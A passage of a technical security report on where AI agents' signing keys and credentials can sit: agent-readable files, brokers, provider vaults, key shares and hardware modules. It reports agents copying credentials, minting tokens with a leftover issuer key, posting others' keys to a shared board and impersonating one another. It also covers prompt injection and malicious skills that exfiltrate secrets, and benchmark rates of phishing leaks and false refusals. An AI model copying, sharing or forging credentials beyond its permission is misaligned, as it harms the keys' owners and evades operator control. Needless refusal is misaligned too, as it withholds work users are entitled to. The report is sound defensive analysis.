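Some agents also signed messages with keys they did not share. Anyone could post to the board under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted accidentally impersonating another and triggering an unwanted action. Agents then began to publish public keys and sign their messages. By the end of that day at least 19 had done so, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. A signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name with that key, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed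 message without checking the signature.

The credentials that agents posted to the board mostly belonged to other people, so the agents lost nothing by sharing them. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would share a valuable credential of its own. But the threat of losing a key may not deter an agent that is willing to lose its whole run for the group.

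## Keys held by the agent's own process

The credentials that OpenAI's agents copied were mostly strings in datasets, secret stores or the settings of running programs, and anything that could read a string could use it. Developers tend to keep their agents' own credentials in similar places. Ganesan calls such credentials ambient bearer secrets because the agent, its subprocesses and other code on the machine can all read them, and they work from anywhere.

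### What the agent's code can read

An agent running under the developer's account can read the developer's key files, and so can any script the agent writes and runs. By default, a program also passes a copy of its environment variables (named values it receives when it starts) to each program it launches. An agent that starts with an API key in its environment therefore gives the key to its compiler, test suite and package installer, unless the runtime removes it first.

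Memory is somewhat better protected. A separate program usually needs debugging rights to read a process's memory, though some systems allow this between programs running under the same account. A library loaded into the process can read all of its memory. This protection is therefore little help if the agent process does the signing, because the signing key has to be in its memory at that moment. Encrypting the key file has the same weakness, because the agent needs some means of decrypting the key and any code it runs can use the same means, as OpenAI's agents did with the leftover issuer key.

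Telling the model to leave the credentials file alone doesn't restrict the programs the model runs. A model that obeys can still install a package whose install script, which never receives the prompt, reads the file. It can also run a diagnostic command that prints every environment variable. To keep the key from the agent's code, the operator has to put it where that code can't access it, which means the agent process no longer holds the key.

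### From a configuration file to the model

Suppose a user wants an agent to query a company database through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The user pastes the database password into the configuration file of the application that hosts the agent. When the application starts, it reads the file and launches the server, passing the password as a command-line argument or an environment variable. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes this as the way most MCP servers get their credentials, including official ones for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. One reason is that some services don't support OAuth, so their tools need a long-lived key.

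The password is now in a file and in a running process. If the application passed it as a command-line argument, other programs on the machine may be able to read it, and the agent framework may log it. Then a query fails, and the server returns an error message that includes the whole connection string. The runtime passes the message to the model, so the password is also in the conversation, on the model provider's servers and in any transcript the runtime saves. This can happen without an attack, even if the model follows every instruction. The user has to change the password, because deleting it from the configuration file would remove only one of the copies.

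Signing keys can leak in much the same way. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for packaging Mac applications that writes a 4,096-bit signing key, unencrypted, to the machine's shared temporary directory. Any program that copies the key before the add-on deletes it can sign software as the developer.

### How common the practice is

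The Astrix figures given earlier (88% of MCP servers need credentials and 53% rely on static ones) are rough estimates based on README files rather than code. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) explains that Astrix used a language model to classify the READMEs of 5,205 repositories, about 30% of which turned out not to contain real servers. For 26.4% of servers, the README mentioned credentials but the model could not identify their type, so the share with static credentials could be well above 53%. Skverer also doubts the 88% figure, because the model was probably wrong about whether some servers needed a credential. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

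Astrix, which sells credential management, released a free tool along with the survey. The tool fetches a secret from a vault and starts the MCP server with the secret in its environment variables. This removes the copy in the configuration file, but the server and anything it launches can still read the secret, so Skverer's claim that the tool leaves no exposed secrets on the host machine is too strong.

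GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that public commits on GitHub in 2025 contained 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. Most of these secrets probably had nothing to do with agents. But leaked keys for AI services rose by 81%, to about 1.28 million, and MCP configuration files contained 24,008 distinct secrets, of which GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 were valid. Popular setup guides often include instructions to put keys in these files. The count covers only published files, so it is a poor measure of how many secrets are stored in such files on private machines.

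Coding agents may be adding to the leaks. Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian cautions that developers still decide what to accept and publish. The two groups may also differ in other ways. For instance, people may use Claude Code more for projects that need API keys.

Leaked secrets often keep working for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, over 64% were still valid in January 2026. NIST staff say that many operators run short-lived agents but don't give them equally short-lived credentials. A long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a first version working, and it may remain valid long after the agent has finished.

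### Skills that print their credentials

A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Chen and colleagues took a stratified random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. They searched the instructions and code for credentials that might reach a log, a file or the network, which left 3,156 candidate skills. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, each marked so it could be identified if it leaked. Each candidate ran three times on its ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions in the material the agent read.

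This left 1,427 suspicious skills. Three reviewers compared each skill with its documentation and cleared 907 because they sent credentials only to the intended destinations. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 separate issues. The reviewers judged 83 of these 520 skills malicious, such as a weather skill that read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker, and attributed the issues in the remaining 437 to carelessness.

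Debug logging accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, or 73.5%. While testing, developers had added lines that printed tokens to the screen, then left them in. This might do little harm on a developer's own machine, but agent frameworks capture printed output and give it to the model. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. Chen and colleagues sometimes give the 73.5% as a share of all issues, but debug logging accounted for 59% of the full 1,708.

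Of the carelessly written skills, 107 had credentials directly in their files, where anyone who downloaded the skill could read them. Some of these skills also had the logging problem. Developers removed many of the credentials after a warning, but those credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

The 3.1% figure probably undercounts leaks, since the first search would have missed unusual code. It also excludes skills that can read secrets but don't leak them. Many frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, where they can all read the same environment variables and configuration files. A skill that doesn't leak now could start after one update, without asking for new permissions.

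### How well models guard what they can read

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would give credentials to phishing sites, which imitate a real service to collect logins. The agents had passwords and personal details for 15 fictional services, and tools for opening pages and submitting forms in a sandbox. Every phishing scenario had a legitimate counterpart. In the 512 directed scenarios, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the 256 autonomous scenarios, the user only asked the agent to sort an inbox, which contained one phishing or legitimate message among unrelated email.

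A leak meant that the agent had submitted account information to an unauthorised destination, according to the sandbox's records. A false refusal meant that it had submitted no form in a legitimate scenario. The results for six of the seven models, in percent, were:

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
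| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 |

The seventh, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked in 76.7% of directed phishing runs. All seven leaked less and had more false refusals in the autonomous setting.

The rise in false refusals is partly due to how the responses were scored. A user who asks an agent to sort an inbox may not want it to log in anywhere, so an agent that leaves a genuine message for the user to handle has arguably done its job. Comparisons within the directed setting are less affected by this problem. There, when the user's wording was cautious, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell by 50.5 percentage points, but its completion rate for legitimate logins also fell by 46.9 points. Qwen3.5-9B leaked less and completed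 slightly more legitimate logins.

More specific help worked better. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the agents each service's official domain and told them to compare it with the link, five of the seven models improved on both measures. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, which is still high for an agent with a bank password. Some of the remaining leaks are less alarming than ordinary phishing, because the benchmark also counts an unencrypted page at the correct address as unauthorised. Opus 4.8 submitted details in 90.6% of those cases, compared with 9.4% for misspelled domains.

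In the autonomous setting, a policy that told agents to release account information only to trusted destinations affected models differently. GPT-5.6-luna leaked less, and its completion rate for legitimate tasks rose by 46.9 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell by 10.5 points, but its completion rate fell by 56.3. An operator would have to test such an instruction on each model, and perhaps again after each update. Even if a model never fell for phishing, a subprocess could still read the key from its file.

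### Nx and Shai-Hulud

Two attacks in 2025 showed what thieves could do with credentials stored this way. On 26 August, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of the Nx project's packages for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account. The packages searched users' machines for secrets and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that the targets included tokens for GitHub and npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages), SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and environment variable files. Ganesan adds that the malware also used AI command-line tools already installed on the machines to search for secrets.

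Two days later, an attacker used the stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 5,500 private repositories belonging to over 400 users and organisations. The attacker no longer needed the victims' machines, because GitHub accepted the tokens from anywhere. SSH keys are signing keys rather than tokens, but a copy of an unencrypted key file also works from anywhere. Nx has since adopted npm's Trusted Publishers system, which needs no stored publishing token, and a person now approves each release.

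The Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025. It compromised over 500 npm packages and took GitHub tokens and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm logged in to npm as each victim and released infected versions of their packages. It could then take tokens from anyone who installed one of those versions.

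A second wave in November left data on what the infected machines had held. GitGuardian found 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 distinct secrets across 6,943 machines, an average of about nine occurrences per secret. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets and 405 held over a hundred. Machines that build and test software automatically, a job that also suits coding agents, made up 59% of the total.

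### The case for agent-held keys

Keeping the key in the agent's process means the developer needs no extra service, and the agent can sign a commit or a message without a network connection. The developer can also move the agent to another model provider or host by moving its files, without depending on the old provider to release anything. This may well be the sensible choice for a test account with no valuable data.

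But anything that makes a key easy to move also makes it easy to copy. If the developer can move the key file to a new host, so can the agent or a thief, and the old host may still have a copy. An agent can also move without its key. In Ganesan's design, when a session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new credential with no more authority than the old one, and the laptop's key stays where it is. This takes more work than moving the key, and it needs services that will accept the new credential.

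Some designers want more than convenience. They want an agent to have a lasting identity of its own, which no operator can replace or reassign. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built a small example on the test network of Solana, a public blockchain. It derives the agent's neural-network weights W from its signing key sk:

W = HKDF(sk, tag); C = Hash(W)

HKDF is a standard function that turns a short secret into a longer string of random-looking values, and the tag is a fixed label. The blockchain records C when the agent registers. At every later step, the agent must sign its new state and prove that it computed it with weights matching C. An operator who substitutes other weights cannot get the next step accepted, even with the key. The agent ran for 2.36 days, with two restarts and no rejected steps. However, it has only 416 weights, which are never trained, so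 it is very different from a language model.

The design prevents an operator from changing the weights unnoticed, but the operator still controls the agent. The host keeps the signing key unencrypted in a single process. Suzuki acknowledges that whoever obtains the key has the agent's full authority, that the operator can halt or seize the agent, and that there is no way to recover after a theft. Theft is worse than usual because the agent's identity is tied so closely to one key that replacing the key would also mean replacing the weights.

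Two agents started from one key have the same weights, and in Suzuki's tests such a pair behaved identically. The blockchain keeps them to a single history. When Suzuki submitted two competing transactions for the same step, it accepted one and rejected the other. But it accepts whichever arrives first, so a thief's transaction could get in before the original agent's. The original agent could then continue only if it learned or worked out the new state. If the two copies cooperate and share each new state, they can take turns, and the public record will show one agent.

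Most services have no such history to check. A package registry that recognises the agent by its public key will accept signatures from every copy. Ganesan proposes including a counter in each signature, so that a service can revoke the credential if the number fails to increase. This would detect a thief and an owner using the same key without knowing about each other, but it would miss copies that tell one another the last number used, which agents able to share a key could also do.

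## Keys held by a broker, by the model provider or in shares

An agent cannot copy a key that it never receives. The developer can give the key to a broker, which uses it on the agent's behalf, or leave it with the company that hosts the agent. The developer can also split the key into shares, so that no holder can sign alone. In each case the developer has to trust another party with some of the signing power that the agent would otherwise hold.

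### How a broker carries out a request

Suppose a broker, rather than the release agent, now holds the token for the package registry. The agent asks the broker to publish version 2.1 of a package. The broker checks the request against rules the developer wrote. If the rules allow it, the broker adds the token outside the agent's sandbox and sends the request to the registry. It then removes any credentials from the registry's reply and passes the reply to the agent. The agent learns that the release worked, but the token has never been in its files, memory or conversation.

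*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that works this way. When the agent opens a session, the broker uses the operating system to identify the calling process instead of relying on the name the agent gives. The agent then requests permission for a narrow action, such as sending POST requests with a set body structure to one path on one host. If the policy permits this, the broker returns a handle that refers to the permission. Each time the agent uses the handle, it includes a sequence number, a nonce and a timestamp. The broker checks these, confirms that the request matches the permission, adds the API key and sends the request. It also keeps a log in which each entry depends cryptographically on the one before, so altering an old entry leaves evidence.

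A handle works only in the session the broker created it for, so another agent couldn't use a copy. The first agent could still send requests on the other's behalf.

CapSeal is stricter with SSH keys, which are used to log in to remote machines. Developers often let a program request signatures from an SSH key without letting it read the key. Jin and colleagues rejected this because limits on how the program uses the signatures are hard to enforce. CapSeal's broker instead logs in, runs a command that fits an approved template and returns a limited amount of output.

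*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, uses a much simpler broker, a small proxy in a separate container beside each agent. The agent sends an ordinary request to a local address, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent cannot read the keys but can still send requests through the proxy, which limits their destination, size and rate.

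### Vaults that hand over the secret

A vault is a service that stores secrets and controls who can retrieve them. Some vaults give the secret to a program at run time, as with the Astrix tool, and the program can then copy the secret. A broker may also store its secrets in a vault, but it retrieves them itself and gives the agent only the result of each request.

Because products of both kinds use the word "vault", a developer has to check where the real secret is at the moment of use.

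### Tests of brokers

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their own company. On 27 September 2026 they ran two sets of probes from code inside its sandbox. One set could use a connection to GitHub, and the other could use one to FRED, an economic data service.

The probes searched environment variables and 12 common credential locations, and tried to reach the internal services that give cloud machines their credentials. They also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and to unrelated services that should not get the credential. All 16 probes had the expected result. An authenticated GitHub request succeeded even though the code that made it had no credential, so a missing network connection does not explain the results.

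The study had no condition without the vault, so it can't compare leak rates with and without it. It also didn't test whether a hostile prompt could make an agent misuse the connection. Kenney and colleagues say running an established prompt-injection benchmark would be the most valuable extension. They also didn't test redirects, the capture of refreshed OAuth tokens or a compromised destination. A compromised destination could matter a good deal, since it receives the real credential and might send it back to the agent.

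The FRED connection failed because the vault put the key in a header, while the service required it in the web address. The error leaked nothing, but it shows that an operator can store a key safely and still configure it wrongly.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for connections with too much authority fell only from 20 to 15, because a token with permission to delete files can still be used to delete them when a vault holds it. These scores are the researchers' judgements and don't come from the probes.

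The *CapSeal* evaluation compares results with and without a broker. In the HTTP trials, prompts that asked for an API key exposed it every time in two systems that gave the agent the key, and never with CapSeal. No system leaked SSH keys. Scripts controlled the trials, so the 100% exposure rate doesn't indicate how often a real model would reveal a key.

The trials also included requests to forbidden hosts and commands outside the agent's permission. None succeeded in any system, including the two without a broker, so the evaluation provides no evidence that a broker reduces misuse, although it is good evidence that a broker can hide a key. The broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to avoid one.

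### Credentials in a provider's hosted service

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Managed Agents, its service for running customers' agents, first kept everything in one container, where the code Claude wrote ran beside the credentials. A prompt injection could expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic considered narrowing the credentials' permissions, but thought this would rely on assumptions about what Claude could not do with limited access. It instead moved the credentials out of the sandbox where Claude's code runs.

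When Claude calls an MCP tool, a proxy now finds the right credential in a vault and contacts the outside service. Command-line tools need a different method because they expect to read a key from an environment variable. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, that variable contains a meaningless placeholder. Anthropic's system replaces it with the real key when a request leaves the sandbox for a destination the customer has approved.

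The customer can restrict this replacement to request headers. Without the restriction, an agent tricked into posting the placeholder as a comment on an approved site could publish the real key.

A tool that computes a signature from a placeholder will produce an invalid one. The real secret also replaces the placeholder only in outgoing requests, so if a tool uses the secret to obtain a session token, that token arrives in the sandbox unprotected and the agent can copy it. Anthropic advises customers to obtain such tokens themselves and store them in the vault.

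For code repositories, Anthropic uses an access token to set up the link between the sandbox and the repository, and reports that the agent never handles the token. In the post, Anthropic does not explain where the token is stored afterwards. If it were in the repository's configuration file, code in the sandbox could read it.

OpenAI uses placeholders in its own hosted service. One list sets which hosts the sandbox can contact, and another sets which hosts can receive the secret. OpenAI tells customers to keep signing keys in their own application and let the agent request signatures from it, which makes the application the broker.

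The two services differ in how quickly a change takes effect. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, running sessions pick up a replaced key. With OpenAI, a sandbox keeps the key it started with, so the customer has to start a new session to use the replacement. Deleting an OpenAI credential doesn't stop a running session or cancel the token with the service that issued it, so an operator responding to an incident has to stop the session and cancel the token separately.

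Hosted vaults also don't necessarily separate one agent from another. When several agents work in one Anthropic session, the vault's credentials apply to all of them. Any agent set up to use the matching MCP server can authenticate with those credentials without copying or borrowing them.

### Requests signed with the provider's key

Providers also use their own signing keys to identify their agents to websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes how the company's hosted browser signs web requests with a method called Web Bot Auth. Three extra headers on each request contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the address chatgpt.com. The website fetches OpenAI's public keys from that address and uses them to check the signature.

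Willison captured one of these requests from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025. The signature covered the site's name, the request method and the path. It included a nonce and was valid for one hour. It did not cover the body, so anyone who captured the request could have sent different content to the same path within the hour, unless the site checked for reused nonces. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard for this method, allows a signature to cover only the site's name and the provider's address. A captured signature would then work for any request to that site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours.

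According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that someone with a key published at the stated address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

OpenAI's signature identifies the provider. A sample of OpenAI's key directory in Castle's *how to authenticate openai operator requests using http message signatures* contains one key, with the same identifier as the one in Willison's request. If one key signs for all of ChatGPT's agents, a website can't use it to tell two customers apart, or two agents working for one customer. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator but notes that end users can control the agent.

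The signature is still useful because it at least lets a website tell that a request came from ChatGPT's browser rather than the user's own. Ganesan lists services' inability to distinguish an agent's actions from its human user's as a common failure. If the user has logged in, the site also knows whose account is involved. To identify the agent, the site would probably have to ask OpenAI, which could compare the nonce and time with its session records.

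A provider could give each agent its own key, and Meunier and Major recommend this where an operator wants to distinguish its agents. But they advise against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them to track those people. The provider could reduce this problem by replacing each agent's key frequently and keeping the list of users private. Websites would then depend on the provider's records when something went wrong.

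Records of delegation can have the same gap. In the first version of *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which human authorised an agent's work, the issuer's key signs every hand-over between agents. The signature proves that the issuer recorded the hand-over, but not that the named agent made it. The next version is meant to add a key for each agent.

### The cost of concentration

A broker that holds the credentials of a hundred agents can act as any of them, and so can an employee with enough access or an attacker who takes over the broker. Kenney and colleagues mention that in June 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets of Spaces, the applications it hosts for users. The company advised affected users to replace their credentials, though nobody has established that the intruder took or used every secret.

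Moving credentials from agents to a single broker can make losing all of them more likely without increasing the expected loss. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of leaking their own credential, the expected number of leaked credentials is one. If a broker holds all 100 and has a 1% chance of leaking them together, the expected number is still one, but either all of them leak or none do. A broker that doesn't run untrusted code should be harder to compromise than an agent that does. It is also a more attractive target, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, and they suggest running it in protected hardware.

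A provider's web-signing key carries a similar risk, because anyone who stole ChatGPT's key could send requests that websites would attribute to ChatGPT. Meunier and Major's draft includes no way to revoke a key immediately. The provider can remove a stolen key from its published list, but a website may keep accepting the key until its saved copy of the list expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

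The worst key to lose is an issuer key, which signs new tokens. A thief who steals a broker's tokens gets only those tokens, but one who has the issuer key can make more, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A co-author of a draft report for US federal agencies told Fierce Network, in *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, that such attacks are much harder to detect because tokens signed with the stolen key look legitimate.

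The draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends that services limit what they trust each signing key to do. An issuer can start by using a separate key for each customer, so that a stolen key affects only that customer. Relying parties must also check which customer each key is allowed to sign for, or a thief could put another customer's name in the token. Separate keys are also of little use if an attacker takes over a machine that holds them all.

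Galluzzo and Regenscheid also want tokens to state an audience and a scope. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but a thief with the issuer key can write a broader scope into a new one. The relying party therefore has to set its own limit. For example, a package registry could accept an issuer's tokens for publishing packages but never for creating administrators.

Logs can reveal forged tokens if the issuer records the serial number of every token it creates and relying parties record every one they accept:

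tokens accepted − tokens the issuer recorded = tokens to investigate

This comparison would catch a thief who copied the issuer key and made tokens elsewhere. It would miss one who tricked the issuer into making a token in the usual way, because that token would be in both logs. An attacker who controls the issuer might also alter its log, so another organisation should receive each entry as the issuer writes it. Brokers have the same problem. CapSeal keeps its own log and leaves copying it to an outside record for later work, so a compromised broker could act without recording anything. The services it contacted would still have their own records, and comparing those with the broker's log could reveal the missing entries.

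### Splitting a signing key into shares

Threshold signing leaves no single place where a thief can steal the whole key. In a t-of-n scheme, n parties each hold a share of a signing key, and any t of them can produce a signature together. The relying party checks that signature against one public key. *FedPoP* (2025), which uses threshold signatures to prove participation in training a shared model, notes that these signatures hide which holders signed.

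A 2-of-3 scheme can use three points on a straight line. Let d be the signing key, a a random number and q a large prime. The share of holder x is

f(x) = d + a·x (mod q), for x = 1, 2, 3

A single point is consistent with every possible value of d, so one share reveals nothing about the key. Two points determine the line, and therefore d:

d = 2·f(1) − f(2) (mod q)

In a toy example with q = 13, d = 5 and a = 3, the shares are 8, 11 and 1. The first two give 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, and the other pairs also give 5.

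The holders don't have to reveal their shares in order to sign. In a Schnorr signature, a widely used type, the signer chooses a one-time secret r, computes a number c from the message and some public values, and calculates s = r + c·d. Holders 1 and 2 can each calculate part of this, again modulo q:

s₁ = r₁ + 2c·f(1)

s₂ = r₂ − c·f(2)

s₁ + s₂ = (r₁ + r₂) + c·(2·f(1) − f(2)) = r + c·d

The sum is a valid signature, and neither holder has learned d. Practical versions need extra steps to stop a dishonest holder from interfering with the choice of r.

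If one party chooses the key d and distributes the shares, it could keep a copy of the whole key. In *Crossroads* (2026), a design for managing assets on blockchains, the holders instead generate their shares together, so no party ever has the complete key. The scheme can also identify a holder that contributes an invalid part.

Threshold signing appeals to designers of cryptocurrency wallets because anyone with the signing key controls the money and nobody can reverse a completed payment. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes a move towards threshold schemes to avoid losing everything if one key is compromised.

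### Why the holders must be independent

Suppose each of three holders has a probability p of leaking its share. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least two shares leak is

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 1%, this is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single holder of the whole key. But the holders may run on the same host or follow the same hostile instructions. Let ρ be the probability that all three share the same fate, so that either all leak or none does:

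P = ρp + (1 − ρ)(3p² − 2p³)

If ρ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 0.51%, and most of the benefit is lost. If ρ is 1, splitting the key has no benefit.

The same 2-of-3 scheme can therefore give very different protection depending on who holds the shares:

| | Owner, provider and broker | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agents sign without outside help? | No, they hold no shares | Yes, if any two cooperate |
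| What could compromise two holders at once? | Shared hosting, or staff with access to both | The same model, prompt injection or message board |
| What if one holder gives its share to another? | The recipient can sign alone | The recipient can sign alone |
| How many holders must refuse to block a signature? | Two | Two |

Three agents may be instances of one model, with the same instructions and a way to communicate. If agent 1 gives its share to agent 2, agent 2 can calculate d and sign alone. If all three exchange shares, there are three complete copies of the key, which is worse than if one agent had held it from the start. OpenAI's agents posted other people's credentials to a shared board, so agents might not keep their shares to themselves. Using three different models might help, but all seven models that Ahmed and colleagues tested gave credentials to phishing sites at least sometimes.

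Counting signatures from separate keys has the same weakness. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a system that requires approval from several people, each with their own key. In 1,000 trials each, the system rejected every attempt to use one signature when it required two and every attempt to count one key twice. But if Alice had given Bob her key, the system would have accepted two signatures from Bob, because it counts keys and can't detect how many independent parties hold them.

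An owner, a provider and a broker are more likely to be independent and have reasons to watch one another. The provider and broker could sign routine requests while the owner is offline. If the provider failed or refused to release an agent, the owner and broker could still sign and move it to another host. The developer gets some of the portability of an agent-held key without giving the agent a key it can copy.

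However, the provider and broker can also sign together against the owner's wishes. In a t-of-n scheme, n − t + 1 parties must refuse in order to block a signature, which here means two. An owner who wants a veto needs a scheme that requires the owner's share every time, and must then be available for every signature. The three parties may also be less separate than they seem. If the broker runs on the provider's servers, or the owner stores a share in the broker's vault, one break-in could expose two shares.

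The holders also need independent information about what they are signing. If the provider and broker both rely on the agent's description of a release, a false description will mislead both. The broker could instead look up the code review directly before contributing its part of the signature.

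## Keys that cannot leave a hardware module

A broker usually stores its keys as data on an ordinary computer, so anyone who takes over the computer can copy them. A hardware module prevents copying by signing on request without revealing the key.

### How a non-exportable key works

Suppose the developer wants to sign the release agent's packages with a key in a hardware module. A setup program asks the module to create a key pair. The module generates both halves internally and stores the signing key. It returns the public key Q and a handle a, which refers to the stored key but discloses nothing about it. The developer registers Q with the package registry. To sign a release, a program sends the module the handle and the package's digest h, and the module returns a signature s:

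Create() = (a, Q); Sign(a, h) = s

The signing key is never in the program's memory, so neither the agent nor a malicious package can copy it from there. A copy of the handle is useless without access to the module.

*A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021) illustrates the benefit with a certification authority. An attacker who gains access to the authority's module has, in the terms used earlier, borrowed the key. The attacker can sign false certificates, but the authority can revoke those once it finds them. If the attacker had copied the root key, the authority would have to revoke the key, which would invalidate every certificate it had signed. An attacker without a copy also has to keep returning to the module, which makes detection more likely.

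### TPMs, HSMs, secure enclaves and TEEs

Four kinds of hardware can protect an agent's keys. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security component found in most PCs and servers. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant machine that banks and certification authorities buy, or rent from a cloud provider. Many phones and laptops have a secure enclave, a small separate processor for keys. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of the main processor's memory that the host's other software cannot read. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) also uses "secure enclave" for TEEs, so a product described as having a secure enclave may have either.

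| | What it isolates | Who can reach it | What it can attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Keys, and a record of the software the machine started | Programs on the machine, if the operating system allows | That this TPM holds a key, and what the machine started |
| HSM | Keys and the operations that use them | Applications with a login, often over a network | On some models, that the module generated a key |
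| Secure enclave | Keys and the processor that uses them | Apps, through the operating system | That a genuine device holds a key and, on some platforms, which app created it |
| TEE | A program or a whole virtual machine, with any keys in its memory | The code inside, and outside programs through whatever interface that code offers | What code it started with, on what processor and firmware |

A TPM is a separate component, while a TEE shares the main processor with untrusted programs, as *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) explains. Sharing the processor makes a TEE more flexible. A TPM will sign any digest an authorised program sends it, but a program in a TEE could hold the signing key and sign only after checking that someone had reviewed the code.

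A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides its contents from the operating system, even a fully compromised one, but the code inside can read everything there. If the agent runs in the same TEE as its key, it can copy the key and send it elsewhere. The developer needs to put the key in a TEE with a separate signing program, and run the agent either outside any TEE or in its own.

### Settings that keep a key inside

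Most HSMs use a standard interface called PKCS#11, in which every key has attributes. Focardi and Luccio explain that the "sensitive" attribute stops anyone from reading the key directly, and nobody can switch it off. A sensitive key can still leave the module in encrypted form if its "extractable" attribute is on. Once a user switches "extractable" off, nobody can switch it back on. An agent's signing key should have "extractable" off from the start.

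The TPM 2.0 specification has a similar flag, fixedTPM, which ties a key to one TPM. Without it, someone with the right authorisation may be able to duplicate the key to another TPM. A second flag, sensitiveDataOrigin, records whether the TPM generated the key itself. A TPM can sign a statement that covers both flags, so a package registry could refuse to register a key that lacked them.

Importing an existing key gives a weaker guarantee, because the key has already been outside the module and no setting can find or delete any copies made there. If the developer moves an old SSH key into a TPM, a backup of the original file will still work, and so will any copy an earlier agent made. A TPM will not accept an imported key with fixedTPM set. Focardi and Luccio also warn that another device may hold the same key with less restrictive attributes.

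A key that cannot leave its module is lost if the module breaks. If a TPM broke, the developer would have to register a new key for the release agent. Cloud HSMs avoid this problem by synchronising keys across a cluster, using a mechanism outside the PKCS#11 standard, so a "non-exportable" key may be in several modules that the provider runs.

### When one key can wrap another

Companies also back up keys and move them between modules by wrapping, which means that the module encrypts one key with another and exports the result. If k₁ is the key to protect and k₂ is the wrapping key, the exported value is

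c = Encrypt(k₂, k₁)

This is safe only if nobody outside can decrypt c. But PKCS#11 allows the same key to both wrap other keys and decrypt ordinary data. The module can't distinguish a wrapped key from any other encrypted data, so a user with both permissions can have it decrypt c and return k₁ in readable form. Jolyon Clulow published this weakness in 2003. Each command is legitimate by itself, but together they let a user extract the key, much as agents can cause harm by pooling permissions that are safe separately.

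Forbidding the two roles on one key isn't enough, because the same key can exist under two handles, or in two modules, with a different role in each. Focardi and Luccio propose a configuration in which every sensitive key is either non-extractable or exportable only under a trusted wrapping key. Only a security officer can mark a key as trusted, and does so only for keys that a designated key manager has generated inside the module. These wrapping keys must be non-extractable and can only wrap and unwrap other keys. Ordinary applications, which would include agents, may use keys they don't own but can't change those keys' attributes. Amazon's CloudHSM already supports this separation.

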